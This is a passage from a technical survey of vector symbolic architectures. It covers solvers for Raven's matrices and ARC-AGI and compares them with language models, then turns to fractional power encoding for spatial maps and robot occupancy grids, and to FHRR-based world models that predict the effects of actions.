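Rel-SAR's score of 98.0 percent is close to the 97.6 percent of DRNet, a neural network without vector algebra. On the three-by-three grid, Rel-SAR scored 98.1 percent from images, compared with NVSA's 54.3 percent. But its more flexible rule learner transfers less well. When Sun and colleagues left the "distribute three" rule out of the training examples for colour, Rel-SAR solved only 70.7 percent of the puzzles that needed it, while ARLC solved 99.8 percent. They suggest that colour is harder because it takes a wider range of values than type or size.

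### Comparisons with language models

Hersche and colleagues compared ARLC with two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, on puzzles with one central shape. All three systems received the correct attribute values instead of images. ARLC received them as vectors, and the language models received them as rows of numbers in text, with a separate question for each attribute. For each question, the researchers took the most common of seven answers from the language model. A program then chose the candidate that matched the most predicted values.

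GPT-4 scored 46.8 percent when it received all the attributes at once and had to choose among the candidates. Its score rose to 93.2 percent when it predicted each missing value separately, with the vote over seven answers.

The remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. In the subtraction puzzle, the first two rows were 8, 2, 6 and 1, 0, 1, and the third began with 8, 7. GPT-4 completed the third row with 6, which continues it as a countdown but doesn't fit the first two rows. Of the 68 GPT-4 errors that the researchers analysed, 32 fitted a rule that someone might infer from only part of the matrix.

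The next table gives the results for the original puzzles and for the longest version of I-RAVEN-X, which has ten panels per row and values up to 1,000. The arithmetic columns show how often each system predicted the right value for an attribute with an arithmetic rule.

| System | Whole puzzle, 3×3 | Arithmetic, 3×3 | Whole puzzle, 3×10 | Arithmetic, 3×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
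| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 45.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| ARLC, learned rules (mean of five runs) | 98.6% | 99.2% | 82.8% | 95.3% |
| ARLC, programmed rules | 99.6% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The language models solved about three quarters of the long puzzles despite doing so badly on arithmetic, because most attributes follow other rules and a puzzle can be solved with only some of the answer's values predicted correctly. On whole puzzles, the learned version of ARLC beat GPT-4 by only about six points on average.

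This comparison gives ARLC a large advantage on arithmetic. ARLC trained on puzzles with exactly these rules, and its encoding adds numbers by design. The language models had no special training for the task and were prompted to return only the missing numbers, so they could not work through the sums in writing.

*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), from the same group, tested two reasoning models that do write out intermediate steps, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. Both were better at arithmetic than the earlier models, though still imperfect. To imitate unreliable vision, the researchers then added irrelevant attributes with random values and replaced exact values with probabilities. o3-mini's accuracy fell from 86.6 percent on the original I-RAVEN to 17.0 percent on the long puzzles with this added uncertainty, and R1's fell from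 80.6 to 23.2 percent. Guessing among the eight candidates would give 12.5 percent. ARLC's accuracy fell only from 98.6 to 88.0 percent.

The vector encoding handles uncertainty well, representing a spread of possible values as a weighted sum, whereas the language models had to work with long lists of probabilities in text. But both reasoning models date from January 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then. The scores are also a poor guide to how a model would perform if it could write and run a short program, which could do the sums exactly.

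### Puzzles without a fixed set of rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) is a harder test for systems with built-in rules, because each task has its own rule. A task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the exact output for a new grid, with no list of possible answers to choose from. The rule might be to colour the tallest stripe blue and the shortest red, or to move four pieces together into a hollow square.

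Joffe and Eliasmith's solver represents each object in a grid with three vectors, one each for its colour, centre and shape. Its designers supplied six ways of dividing a grid into objects and 11 operations, such as recolouring an object or moving it until it hits something. The solver first looks for the simplest set of operations that explains the examples, using similarities between vectors to decide what to try first. It then trains very small neural networks on the examples to learn when each operation applies, and needs no earlier training.

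This solver solved 10.8 percent of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, and 3.0 percent of the 400 public evaluation tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a newer and harder version, it solved none of the 120 evaluation tasks.

The solver often found rules that fit the examples but failed on a new grid. It reproduced all the examples in 48.8 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, over four times as many as it solved. One reason is that its operations include creating any object at any place, so a rule can reproduce almost any output without capturing the pattern behind it.

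On simpler tests, the solver's results depended heavily on which operations it had been given. It scored 83.1 percent on 1D-ARC, which uses grids with a single row. It solved every task that involved moving an object one, two or three squares, while GPT-4 solved between 24 and 66 percent of them. But on tasks that required flipping an object, which was not among its operations, it scored 12 percent and GPT-4 scored 70 percent.

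Similar vectors can also cause the solver to make mistakes. In Sort-of-ARC, it must move only objects of a certain colour or shape. It got every colour task right but only 89 percent of the shape tasks, because colours have unrelated vectors while shapes can have very similar ones. For instance, after learning to move O-shaped objects, it might also move U-shaped ones.

*Abstract Reasoning with Vector Symbolic Algebras* (Joffe, 2026) describes a second solver that uses vectors to represent programs as well. It scored 13.5 percent on the training tasks and 3.5 percent on the evaluation tasks. Its search was 235 times more efficient than brute force. Together, the two solvers reached 21.0 and 6.3 percent. These figures are close to the sums of their separate scores, so the solvers mostly succeed on different tasks.

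Leading language models score far higher. In December 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition based on the test, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent on a separate set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 87.5 percent with much more computation. Joffe and Eliasmith cite one estimate that people score about 85 percent. In their 2025 paper, they still described the test as extremely difficult for "even the most advanced" AI systems. Joffe changed this to "all but the most advanced" in the thesis.

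### General ability or a good fit?

High scores on Raven's matrices mainly reflect how well the algebra fits a known family of rules. Three of the four rules are sums and differences of numbers, and the fourth, distribute three, can be expressed the same way by comparing row totals. An encoding in which binding adds numbers can therefore express all four in one short template. Learn-VRF failed where the fit was poor, as with arithmetic on positions. Rel-SAR succeeded there only because its designers added logical operations, and nobody could do that for every ARC task.

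Transfer to unseen rule-attribute pairs is better evidence of generalisation, since a system that had memorised examples would fail. But the system had already been trained on the rule with other attributes, and its designers had encoded all the attributes in the same way. It therefore did not have to learn that a step in size is like a step in colour, which a person would have to notice to draw the analogy.

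NVSA's speed is a stronger argument for these systems than ARLC's small size. NVSA is fast because it handles many uncertain possibilities at once, which takes a lot of computation in a conventional search. ARLC has 480 adjustable weights, while GPT-3, which scored 86.4 percent on the same kind of puzzle, has 175 billion. But GPT-3 can also do many other things, and a short conventional program could test the four rules on the supplied numbers without any weights.

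The systems are also easier to inspect than a large neural network. A person can read the formula Learn-VRF learned, check that it is correct, and see why it cannot solve certain puzzles. Designers can write a rule directly into ARLC and then improve it with training.

The evidence that ARLC generalises to longer problems is only partly convincing. After training on values up to 50, it could handle values up to 1,000 and needed only a larger codebook. But to extend rows from three panels to ten, the designers had to enlarge the template from 12 slots to 22 and retrain the system.

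Hersche and colleagues acknowledge that ARLC is tailored to Raven's matrices and that language models are more general. They suggest combining the two, so that a system like ARLC could carry out or check individual steps in a language model's reasoning. The combined system would use ARLC's exact arithmetic and readable rules, and the language model would identify the kind of problem.

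## How can a vector represent a scene or a map?

The solvers for Raven's matrices encode the number 3 by binding together three copies of a base vector. That is enough for shades of grey, but a scene might contain a cup 2.5 units from a wall, and its vector should be close to the one for a cup at 2.6 units. Repeated binding can't encode 2.5, because there is no half copy to bind, and it usually gives neighbouring whole numbers unrelated vectors.

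### Raising a vector to a fractional power

Plate proposed a solution in the early 1990s, now known as fractional power encoding. Let e^(iφⱼ) be component j of an FHRR base vector z, with angle φⱼ. Raising it to the power x multiplies the angle by x:

z(x)ⱼ = e^(iφⱼx)

A component with an angle of 50° at position 1 has an angle of 100° at position 2 and 125° at position 2.5. The power can be any real number, including a negative one. Binding adds angles, so it also adds positions, and unbinding subtracts them. For example, z(2) ∘ z(0.5) = z(2.5).

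*Computing on Functions Using Randomized Vector Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to other schemes. In HRR, the method takes the Fourier transform of the base vector, raises each component to the power x and transforms the result back. It works similarly in sparse block codes, although positions between whole numbers get vectors with fewer zeros. Like repeated binding, the method fails in MAP, where most fractional powers of −1 are not real numbers.

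### How the angles determine similarity

For two positions a distance d apart, the angles in component j differ by φⱼd. Averaging the cosines of these differences gives

similarity = (1/D) Σⱼ cos(φⱼd)

Only the distance matters, not the positions themselves. In a long vector, the average is close to its expected value, which depends on how the designer draws the angles. If they are uniform between −π and π, the expected value is

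(1/2π) ∫ cos(φd) dφ = sin(πd)/(πd)

with the integral running from −π to π. This curve is called the sinc function. If the angles instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the similarity is e^(−σ²d²/2), a bell curve. The table compares the two, with σ = 1 radian for the bell curve.

| Distance | Uniform angles | Normal angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
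| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | −0.21 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.14 |

With uniform angles, the similarity is zero at every whole-number distance, so repeated binding gives neighbouring whole numbers unrelated vectors. The similarity between actual vectors deviates slightly from the curve, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2D) for distant positions, or 0.02 with 1,000 components.

*Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) notes that fractional power encoding is the same construction as random Fourier features, which machine-learning researchers use to quickly approximate methods that compare data points by a similarity function.

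Other choices of angle suit other quantities, such as the hour on a clock. If every angle is a multiple of 30°, the vectors repeat after 12 steps, so 14 o'clock has the same vector as 2 o'clock. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) shows that evenly spaced angles produce a row of sinc curves, one per period, which approaches a single sinc curve as the period grows.

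Designers also have to choose a scale. *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) uses the encoding z^(βx), where β controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. For positions in metres and uniformly distributed angles, β = 5 makes the similarity reach zero at 20 centimetres.

Representing a position in a plane takes two base vectors, X and Y. The vector for the point (x, y) is P(x, y) = Xˣ ∘ Yʸ, and the similarity of two points is the product of their similarities along each axis. With uniform angles, this similarity depends on direction as well as distance. Two points one unit apart have a similarity of 0 along an axis but about 0.13 along a diagonal. Frady and colleagues make similarity depend less on direction by drawing each pair of angles for X and Y from inside a hexagon instead of a square.

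### Storing and querying a scene

A scene is a bundle of objects bound to their positions. With a cup at (2, 3) and a plate at (6, 1), it is

S = cup ∘ P(2, 3) + plate ∘ P(6, 1)

To find the cup, a program unbinds the cup's vector from S and gets P(2, 3) plus noise. To turn this result into coordinates, it can compare it with the vectors for many points and take the best match, but a fine grid requires many comparisons. For a position on a line, Frady and colleagues first compare the result with stored vectors for points 1.6 units apart, then adjust the best match until the similarity stops rising.

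To find out what is at (2, 3), the program unbinds P(2, 3) instead:

S ⊘ P(2, 3) = cup + plate ∘ P(4, −2)

The second term is noise, so cleanup returns the cup. With uniform angles, a query half a unit off still returns the cup at 64 percent strength. This tolerance becomes a problem when objects are close together. If a spoon is a quarter of a unit from the cup, a query at the cup's position also returns the spoon at 90 percent strength. A larger β separates them, but queries must then be more precise.

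Two identical cups in a scene are easier to handle than the two stars in Jackendoff's challenge because their positions distinguish them. Unbinding the cup vector from the scene vector gives a sum of two position vectors, and a search over the map finds two peaks in similarity, one at each cup's position.

Binding also moves the scene:

S ∘ P(1, 0) = cup ∘ P(3, 3) + plate ∘ P(7, 1)

A single binding with P(1, 0) shifts every object in the scene by one unit, however many there are. In FHRR this adds no noise, because each component of P(1, 0) has length 1. The resonator networks that factor images and track camera motion rely on the same property. To move only the cup, we subtract its old object-position pair and add a new one, which requires knowing where the cup is.

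A position vector represents a single point, but a table or a wall covers an area. Frady and colleagues represent an area by adding up the vectors for points inside it, with weights if some points matter more than others. The dot product of this sum with P(x, y) gives the sum's value at (x, y). Binding two such sums adds each point in one to each point in the other and multiplies their weights. If a robot has moved one unit to the right with probability 0.8 and stayed put with probability 0.2, binding its position vector with 0.8P(1, 0) + 0.2P(0, 0) gives a weighted sum of the vectors for its two possible positions.

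### Spatial semantic pointers and grid cells

Joffe and Eliasmith describe the HRR version of this encoding, called spatial semantic pointers. The name comes from the semantic pointer architecture, a framework for modeling thought with simulated neurons that communicate by brief pulses. According to *Exploiting semantic information in a spiking neural SLAM system*, researchers have used it to build Spaun, a brain model with over six million neurons and 20 billion connections.

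The same paper applies the framework to simultaneous localisation and mapping, a robotics problem in which a moving agent has to build a map while working out its position on it. The agent can estimate its position by adding up its movements, but the errors accumulate. The model therefore stores landmarks with their positions and corrects the estimate when the agent encounters a landmark again, which greatly improves accuracy.

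Some of the simulated neurons in this model behave like grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation and memory. As an animal moves around, each grid cell fires at places that form a hexagonal grid. The angle of a single component of P(x, y) changes steadily in one direction, which produces parallel stripes. Adding three sets of these stripes at 120° to one another produces the hexagonal grid.

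In *A Grid Cell-Inspired Structured Vector Algebra for Cognitive Maps* (2025), Krausse, Neftci and colleagues build these triplets into the vector. They replace each complex number with a block of 3 × 3 × 3 simulated neurons that encodes position along three directions. The blocks have five scales, each 1.42 times as large as the one before, following measurements in rats. With 23 orientations per scale, a position takes 3,105 numbers. Moving the activity from each orientation to the next rotates the whole scene around its centre. They used the scheme to track a moving position, look up the locations of objects and answer questions about a family tree.

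The resemblance to grid cells is weak evidence that brains bind vectors, because the hexagons in Krausse and colleagues' scheme result from the directions they chose. Frady and colleagues produced square and other patterns by choosing different angles. *Symbols, Dynamics, and Maps*, a thesis on spatial cognition, argues that data on neural activity and connections cannot fully reveal the brain's algorithms. It calls for models that also explain how spatial cells connect to symbolic thought.

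### Occupancy maps for robots

Robots often need to know which parts of their surroundings are blocked. An occupancy map divides space into small cells and estimates whether each is occupied. Snyder, Gorsich and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Inspired Probabilistic Occupancy Grid Mapping with Hyperdimensional Computing*, build such maps from laser measurements, which give a list of points labelled occupied or empty. Their system works as follows:

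1. It divides the area into quadrants and gives each quadrant two memory vectors, one for occupied points and one for empty points.
2. It encodes each point as a position vector and adds it to the matching memory.
3. To read the map, it takes the dot product of each memory with the vector for every cell.
4. It squares these values and measures how much they vary around each cell, using Shannon entropy, which reduces the background noise. A threshold on the difference between the occupied and empty results then classifies the cell.

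The test used 383,118 points that a robot recorded in a 40-by-36-metre area of an Intel building. Accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen occupied point scores higher than a randomly chosen empty one. The two other methods are the statistical method of Bayesian Hilbert maps and a faster version of it that ignores correlations between different parts of the map.

| Method | Accuracy | Time per scan | Memory |
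|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervectors, D = 200,000 | 0.95 | 125 ms | 6.4 MB |
| Bayesian Hilbert maps | 0.96 | 22,425 ms | 6,400 MB |
| Fast Bayesian Hilbert maps | 0.95 | 463 ms | 0.0448 MB |

The hypervectors are clearly the fastest. They use a thousandth of the memory of the original statistical method, but about 140 times as much as the fast version. The eight vectors contain 1.6 million numbers, roughly twice the number of coordinates for all the recorded points.

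Each vector holds about 48,000 points on average, far too many to recall one by one. The map still works because it only has to show whether a place is occupied. Points on the same wall have similar vectors, so they reinforce each other instead of acting as crosstalk.

Snyder and colleagues also compared the system with EviLOG, a neural network for driving data. The hypervector system needed no training and processed a scan in 98 milliseconds, while EviLOG took about 30 hours to train and 153 milliseconds per scan. The accuracy measures for the two systems were not comparable.

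Robots that use the same base vectors can merge their maps by adding them. In a simulation with two robots, the merged map had an accuracy of 0.974, almost the same as that of the separate maps. On the Intel data, merging maps from four parts of the building gave an accuracy of 0.915, compared with 0.936 for the fast statistical method.

### HRR and FHRR on the same maps

FHRR should be faster than HRR because its binding takes less computation. In *HyperSpace*, the same four researchers (Snyder, Capodieci and colleagues, 2026) test whether this matters in a complete system. They introduce open-source software that divides a spatial task into stages and times each one.

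The task was to store and reconstruct artificial cost maps, which assign each place a number for how undesirable it is for a robot. Each map had 28 × 28 points, with costs that rose with distance from a curved path. The system bound a vector for each point's cost to a vector for its position and added all 784 pairs into a single vector of 8,096 components. To read a point, it unbound the position, optionally cleaned up the result, and converted it back to a number with a codebook or a small neural network.

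FHRR was the fastest overall, but total times were comparable because similarity calculations and cleanup took much of the running time in both schemes. Cleanup reduced the reconstruction error but added time. After 10 to 20 seconds of training, the neural network also gave more accurate values than the codebook.

The reconstructed maps looked similar, though HRR's were slightly noisier near edges and steep changes in cost. Snyder and colleagues attribute this to numerical effects of the Fourier transform, but the size of the vectors is a more likely cause. FHRR's complex numbers take twice the memory of HRR's real ones, 65 kilobytes compared with 32. An HRR vector with the same number of components therefore has only half as many independent angles to average over, so its crosstalk is larger. A fair test of accuracy would give HRR twice as many components.

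Neither scheme compresses the map. An ordinary table of its 784 costs would take about 3 kilobytes, a tenth of the space the HRR vector takes.

### A separate vector for every cell

*Vector Field Transforms* (VFT; Chung, Ding and colleagues, November 2026) divides a map into a grid much finer than quadrants and gives each cell its own hypervector. To record an object, the system adds the object's vector to the cell's vector. No binding is necessary, since the cell indicates the position. To find the object, the system compares the object's vector with each cell's vector and picks the best match.

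The grid is centred on the agent, so when the agent moves, the system copies each cell's vector to a neighbouring cell. If the movement is uncertain, the system blends several possible shifts. Each cell can also have several vectors that hold information of different ages. At every step, the system passes some of each vector's content to the next older one, which leaves a blurred record of the past.

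Chung and colleagues compared this field with a single global vector that sums all objects, each bound to its position and, where the task requires it, to a time code. All hypervectors had 256 components. The next table shows how often each memory returned the right position in the hardest version of each task.

| Task | Field of vectors | One MAP vector | One FHRR vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 objects on an 8 × 8 grid | 100% | 20.3% | 37.3% |
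| 18 objects after 24 moves, 50% movement noise | 55–56% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| 32 objects on a 15 × 15 grid, 12 steps back | 74.8% | 5.8% | 10.6% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the organisation of the memory explains the difference in performance, since the field does equally well with MAP and FHRR. But the memories also differ in size. In the first task, the field stores 64 vectors of 256 numbers each, or 16,384 numbers in total, while the global vector stores only 256.

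### The comparison at equal memory

The capacity formula predicts the global vector's poor scores to within about 3 percentage points. With 147 pairs, 256 components and 64 possible positions, it gives an accuracy of about 18 percent for MAP, compared with the measured 20.3 percent. For FHRR, whose complex components count double, it gives 34 percent, compared with the measured 37.3 percent.

The same calculation shows what longer global vectors should achieve with 147 objects:

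| Memory (MAP) | Numbers stored | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 256 | 18% | 20.3% |
| One vector | 2,048 | 90% | – |
| One vector | 3,800 | 99% | – |
| One vector | 16,384 | over 99.9% | – |
| Field of 64 vectors | 16,384 | over 99.9% | 100% |

The difference between the field and a global vector should disappear at equal memory, because dividing a vector into parts does not add capacity. The field stores an average of 2.3 objects in each 256-component vector, or about 111 components per object, and a global vector of 16,384 components has about the same ratio. In both cases, the right position scores more than seven standard deviations above a typical wrong one.

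Chung and colleagues tested longer vectors and concluded that extra length alone is not enough for the global memory to work in heavy clutter. However, their longest vectors had 2,048 components, an eighth of what the field stores at its standard length. For FHRR with 2,048 components, the formula already gives about 99 percent with 147 objects.

With equal memory, the global vector might even outperform the field at recalling the past. The field for that task has 225 cells with four vectors each, or 230,400 numbers, 900 times as many as the global vector. If the global vector holds 32 objects at 12 time steps, it has 384 terms, more than its 256 components. By the formula, about 12,000 components would be enough for 99 percent accuracy in MAP, while the field reached only 74.8 percent. The field's errors probably arise partly because its age vectors blend neighbouring times, which separate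 time codes keep apart.

The global memory scored under 8 percent on the movement task, although a vector of 256 components should recall the positions of 18 objects about 90 percent of the time. Capacity alone does not explain this gap, so there must be another cause, such as outdated observations that stayed in the sum. Chung and colleagues say that a global memory has no explicit way to update its contents when the viewpoint changes. That is true when the position vectors are unrelated, but with fractional power encoding, one binding shifts the entire scene, and a weighted sum of shifts can represent uncertain movement. The baseline would have been stronger if it had used both.

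The field is faster to search. Finding an object takes 64 comparisons of 256 components, or 16,384 multiplications. With a single vector of 16,384 components, the program has to unbind the object and compare the result with 64 position vectors of the same length, which takes about a million multiplications. The single vector also needs codebook vectors 64 times as long. But the field's grid is fixed, so its contents can move only by whole cells or by blending them, while a global vector can shift by any distance.

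When a whole world state is stored in one vector, the number of facts therefore matters more than the choice between a field and a single sum. Ten objects with 100 possible positions fit easily into 1,000 components. Recording the same objects at 100 time steps makes 1,000 facts, and recalling them as reliably takes about 100,000 components. Keeping only the current state avoids this growth, but the system must then update that state correctly after every action.

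## Can vector operations predict the effects of actions?

Binding a scene vector with P(1, 0) shifts every object one unit to the right. P(1, 0) can therefore serve as the vector for the action "step right", and binding it with the scene vector predicts the action's effect. This works because a designer chose the encoding. A system that learns its own world model must instead learn suitable vectors from examples of a state, an action and the state that followed.

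### Actions as bound vectors

Let φ(s) be the vector for a state s and φ(a) the vector for an action a. The predicted next state is

φ(s′) = φ(s) ∘ φ(a)

In FHRR, binding an action to a state adds the action's angles to the state's angles. A plan is the product of its actions, so "right, right, up" is φ(right) ∘ φ(right) ∘ φ(up). A program can calculate this product once and apply it to any starting state. Unbinding one state from another gives the combined effect of the actions that lead from the first to the second. Feeding each predicted state back into the model gives a prediction many steps ahead, called a rollout.

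This works only if the encoder meets a condition. Let T(s, a) be the state that really follows when an agent takes action a in state s. Then for every state and action,

φ(T(s, a)) = φ(s) ∘ φ(a)

Binding an action's vector to the encoded current state must give the same vector as encoding the next state. Since each action has only one vector, this requires the action to have the same effect in every state.

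That restriction lets the model predict transitions it has not observed. Suppose it has never observed a step right from square D4 of a grid, but has observed the steps up from D4 to D5, right from D5 to E5, and down from E5 to E4. If up and down cancel, the three steps together equal one step right, so φ(D4) ∘ φ(right) must equal φ(E4).

Chung, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture*, train FHRR vectors to meet this condition. Training tries to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

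- **Transition:** ‖φ(s′) − φ(s) ∘ φ(a)‖², the squared distance between the real next state and the predicted one.
- **Inverse actions:** Σ ‖φ(a) ∘ φ(a⁻¹) − 1‖², where a⁻¹ is the action that undoes a, and 1 is the vector of ones.
- **Separation of states:** Σ ⟨φ(sᵢ), φ(sⱼ)⟩², the squared dot products of all pairs of different states.

The three losses have weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.05. Without the third loss, training could give every state the same vector and make every action a vector of ones. The first two losses would then be zero, but the model would be useless. The second loss encodes the designers' knowledge that up undoes down and left undoes right.

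### The grid-world experiment

Chung and colleagues tested the model on a 10 × 10 grid with four actions (up, down, left and right), which gives 400 state-action pairs. They trained on 80 percent of these and held back the rest. The model receives only an arbitrary label for each square, not its coordinates. It learns a 512-component vector for each of the 100 squares and each of the four actions.

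Chung and colleagues compared the FHRR model with three sizes of feedforward network, which pass their input once through a series of layers. Each network joins a state vector of 64 numbers to an action vector of 16 and outputs a vector for the next state. The smallest has slightly fewer parameters than the FHRR model, and the largest has 26 times as many. For rollouts, they ran 500 random action sequences of each length. In the rows marked "with cleanup", every model replaced its prediction with the nearest known state after every second step.

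| Test | FHRR | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, all pairs | 96.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.25% |
| One step, unseen pairs | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.25% |
| 5 steps | 74.6% | 39.8% | 38.0% | 40.8% |
| 20 steps | 34.6% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| 20 steps, with cleanup | 61.4% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 100 steps | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 steps, with cleanup | 38.6% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 3.2% |

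The first two rows show that the feedforward networks memorised their training data. All three got all 320 training pairs right, but the largest got only one of the 80 unseen pairs right. The FHRR model got 70 of the unseen pairs right but missed about five of the training pairs.

On 20-step rollouts with cleanup, the FHRR model is 61.4 percent accurate and the medium network is 7.8 percent accurate. The abstract reports this difference of 53.6 percentage points as 53.6 percent higher accuracy. Without cleanup, the difference is 30.6 points. At 100 steps without cleanup, all the models are close to the 1 percent expected from guessing.

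The rollout comparison is also not fully independent of the first test. A network that has learned only 80 percent of the transitions would complete about 1 percent of 20-step rollouts if its errors were independent and permanent. The networks' scores of 2.0 to 6.2 percent are therefore mostly another consequence of the unseen pairs, and they provide little evidence of how quickly each kind of model drifts on transitions it has learned.

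### What the walls do

The FHRR model's accuracy is 96.3 percent after one step and, without cleanup, 34.6 percent after 20 steps. If its errors were independent, the 20-step accuracy would be about 47 percent. The edges of the grid are a likely reason for the gap.

Chung and colleagues' grid does not wrap around at its edges. They do not describe what happens when the agent walks into an edge, but all 400 state-action pairs have a next state, and the usual convention is that the agent stays where it is. If so, 40 of the pairs break the condition on the encoder. For a square s in the top row, the condition for "up" becomes φ(s) ∘ φ(up) = φ(s). Unbinding φ(s) from both sides leaves φ(up) = 1, which would mean that "up" never moves the agent.

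Walls also make actions irreversible. An agent that moves up and ends in the top row may have started in the row below or in the top row itself. Binding with a vector of angles is always reversible, so it cannot merge two states into one.

The model can still get most blocked moves right for a single step, because it predicts a point just beyond the edge, and the nearest known state to that point is usually the edge square. Without cleanup, however, the vector stays beyond the edge. After a blocked move up, a move down then returns the vector to the top row, while the real agent moves to the second row.

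If this explanation is right, rollouts without cleanup should succeed about as often as a random walk avoids the walls. The second column below gives that probability for a random starting square, assuming that blocked moves leave the agent in place.

| Steps | Walks that never hit a wall | Accuracy without cleanup | Accuracy expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 74.6% | 83% |
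| 20 | 34% | 34.6% | 47% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The match is close, especially at 20 steps. Some excess at five steps is expected, because a walk that first hits a wall on its last step still ends at the right square. The learned vectors therefore seem to compose almost perfectly in open space and fail at the edges. On a grid that wrapped around, no move would be blocked and the condition could hold exactly, with every angle a multiple of 36°.

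Cleanup helps because it returns the predicted state to the grid. Doing this only every second step leaves some errors. For example, "up" into the wall followed by "down" still gives the wrong square. Walls can also correct errors. If the model places the agent one row too high, enough upward steps will bring both the real and the predicted agent to the top row. This may be why accuracy after 100 steps with cleanup is 38.6 percent, far higher than it would be if errors were permanent.

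But cleanup needs a list of every state, which is easy to make for 100 squares but not for ten objects that can each be in any of 100 positions, since they have 10²⁰ joint arrangements. A program could store the scene as a bundle and clean up each object's position separately, which takes only ten searches of 100 entries. In that case, it would have to apply the action only to the object that moves.

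### Were the comparisons fair?

The three feedforward networks differ only in size, and none is designed so that "right" means the same thing in every square. Their results show that a model without this assumption cannot predict the missing transitions, but they do not show that binding is the best way to build the assumption in. A network that received coordinates and predicted the change in them would probably generalise too, as would a few lines of conventional code. Chung and colleagues cite earlier neural world models that exploit symmetry, but did not test against them.

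The noise test has a similar weakness. Chung and colleagues added random noise to each prediction, with a standard deviation of up to 5, and measured one-step accuracy. The FHRR model stayed above 80 percent, while the medium network did much worse. The abstract describes this as four times higher robustness, but the FHRR state vectors have 512 components and the network's have 64. If the components are similar in size, the extra length alone makes the margin against noise about 2.8 times as large. In Chung and colleagues' own tests, longer FHRR vectors were more robust.

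The work is limited to small environments with discrete states, and continuous, stochastic or partially observable environments remain an open challenge.

### Actions whose order matters

Component-wise binding gives the same product in any order. That suits steps on an open grid, where "up, right" and "right, up" lead to the same square. It fails for a robot that turns and walks, because the model predicts the same vector whichever the robot does first. A robot facing north that turns right and then steps forward ends up one square to the east, but if it steps first and then turns, it ends up one square to the north.

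Ignoring the order of actions can do worse than confuse a few pairs. Suppose a robot on a line can only step forward, f, or turn round, t. Turning round twice changes nothing, so t ∘ t = 1. Turning, stepping, turning and stepping again also returns the robot to its starting position and direction, so t ∘ f ∘ t ∘ f = 1. If order does not matter, the two turns in the second equation cancel and leave f ∘ f = 1, which wrongly implies that two steps forward return the robot to where it started. Training cannot remove this contradiction, because it follows from the algebra.

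*Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* replaces each complex number in an FHRR vector with an m × m matrix. Binding multiplies the matrices at matching positions, so the result generally depends on their order. The matrices are unitary, so each has an exact inverse and preserves the length of any vector it multiplies. When m = 1, this is ordinary FHRR.

Matrices with two rows are enough for the robot on a line. Writing a semicolon between rows, let

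f = [e^(iα), 0; 0, e^(−iα)] and t = [0, 1; 1, 0]

Multiplying t by itself gives the identity matrix, as it should, because two turns cancel out. The product t f t is [e^(−iα), 0; 0, e^(iα)], the inverse of f, so turning round, stepping forward and turning round again amounts to a step backwards. The product f f still represents two steps forward.

Binding takes more computation as the matrices get larger. A hypervector of D matrices, each m × m, contains Dm² numbers, and binding two of them takes about Dm³ multiplications. For a hypervector of 900 numbers with m = 3, that is 2,700 multiplications, compared with 900 for an FHRR vector of the same length. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* found that larger matrices did not reduce how many items a vector of a given total length could hold. Vectors with larger matrices held far more than FHRR vectors when products of the same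 items in different orders counted as different, because FHRR binding gives the same product in any order.

Permutations are another way to make order matter. Kanerva notes that most permutations do not commute, and that permutations of D components can represent every finite group of up to D elements. A designer could therefore represent turning by a permutation and walking by binding. Chung, Lillemark and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Space Projection and Unified Complex-Valued Acceleration*, argue that permutations are inefficient in hardware because they move every component through memory while doing almost no computation. Their chip design uses matrix-valued binding instead. They also show that comparing two matrix-valued hypervectors amounts to an ordinary dot product of all their entries, so the matrices add computation to binding but not to cleanup.

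Unitary matrices and permutations cannot model walls, because both are reversible and so cannot merge two states. A general matrix could, but unbinding would then no longer recover the earlier state. The grid-world paper describes matrix-valued binding in an appendix but reports no results for it, so it is unknown how well this method can learn to predict turning and walking.

### Cognitive map learners

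A closely related model, the cognitive map learner, adds the action vector to the state vector instead of binding the two (Stöckl, Yang and Maass, 2024, *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*). It starts with random vectors for states and actions. After each move, it compares the actual next state vector with the sum of the previous state and action vectors, then adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce the difference.

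Adding and binding are similar operations, because FHRR binding adds angles. The grid-world model is therefore in effect a cognitive map learner whose numbers wrap around after 360°. Both operations also ignore the order of their inputs.

Stöckl and colleagues use the learned vectors for planning as well as prediction. The difference between the goal's vector and the current state's vector is approximately the sum of the actions on a path between them. If the action vectors are nearly orthogonal, actions on that path have a large dot product with the difference, and other actions have a dot product near zero. The planner therefore works as follows:

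1. It subtracts the current state from the goal.
2. It takes the dot product of the result with every action vector.
3. It rules out actions that are unavailable in the current state.
4. It takes the remaining action with the highest score, then starts again from the new state.

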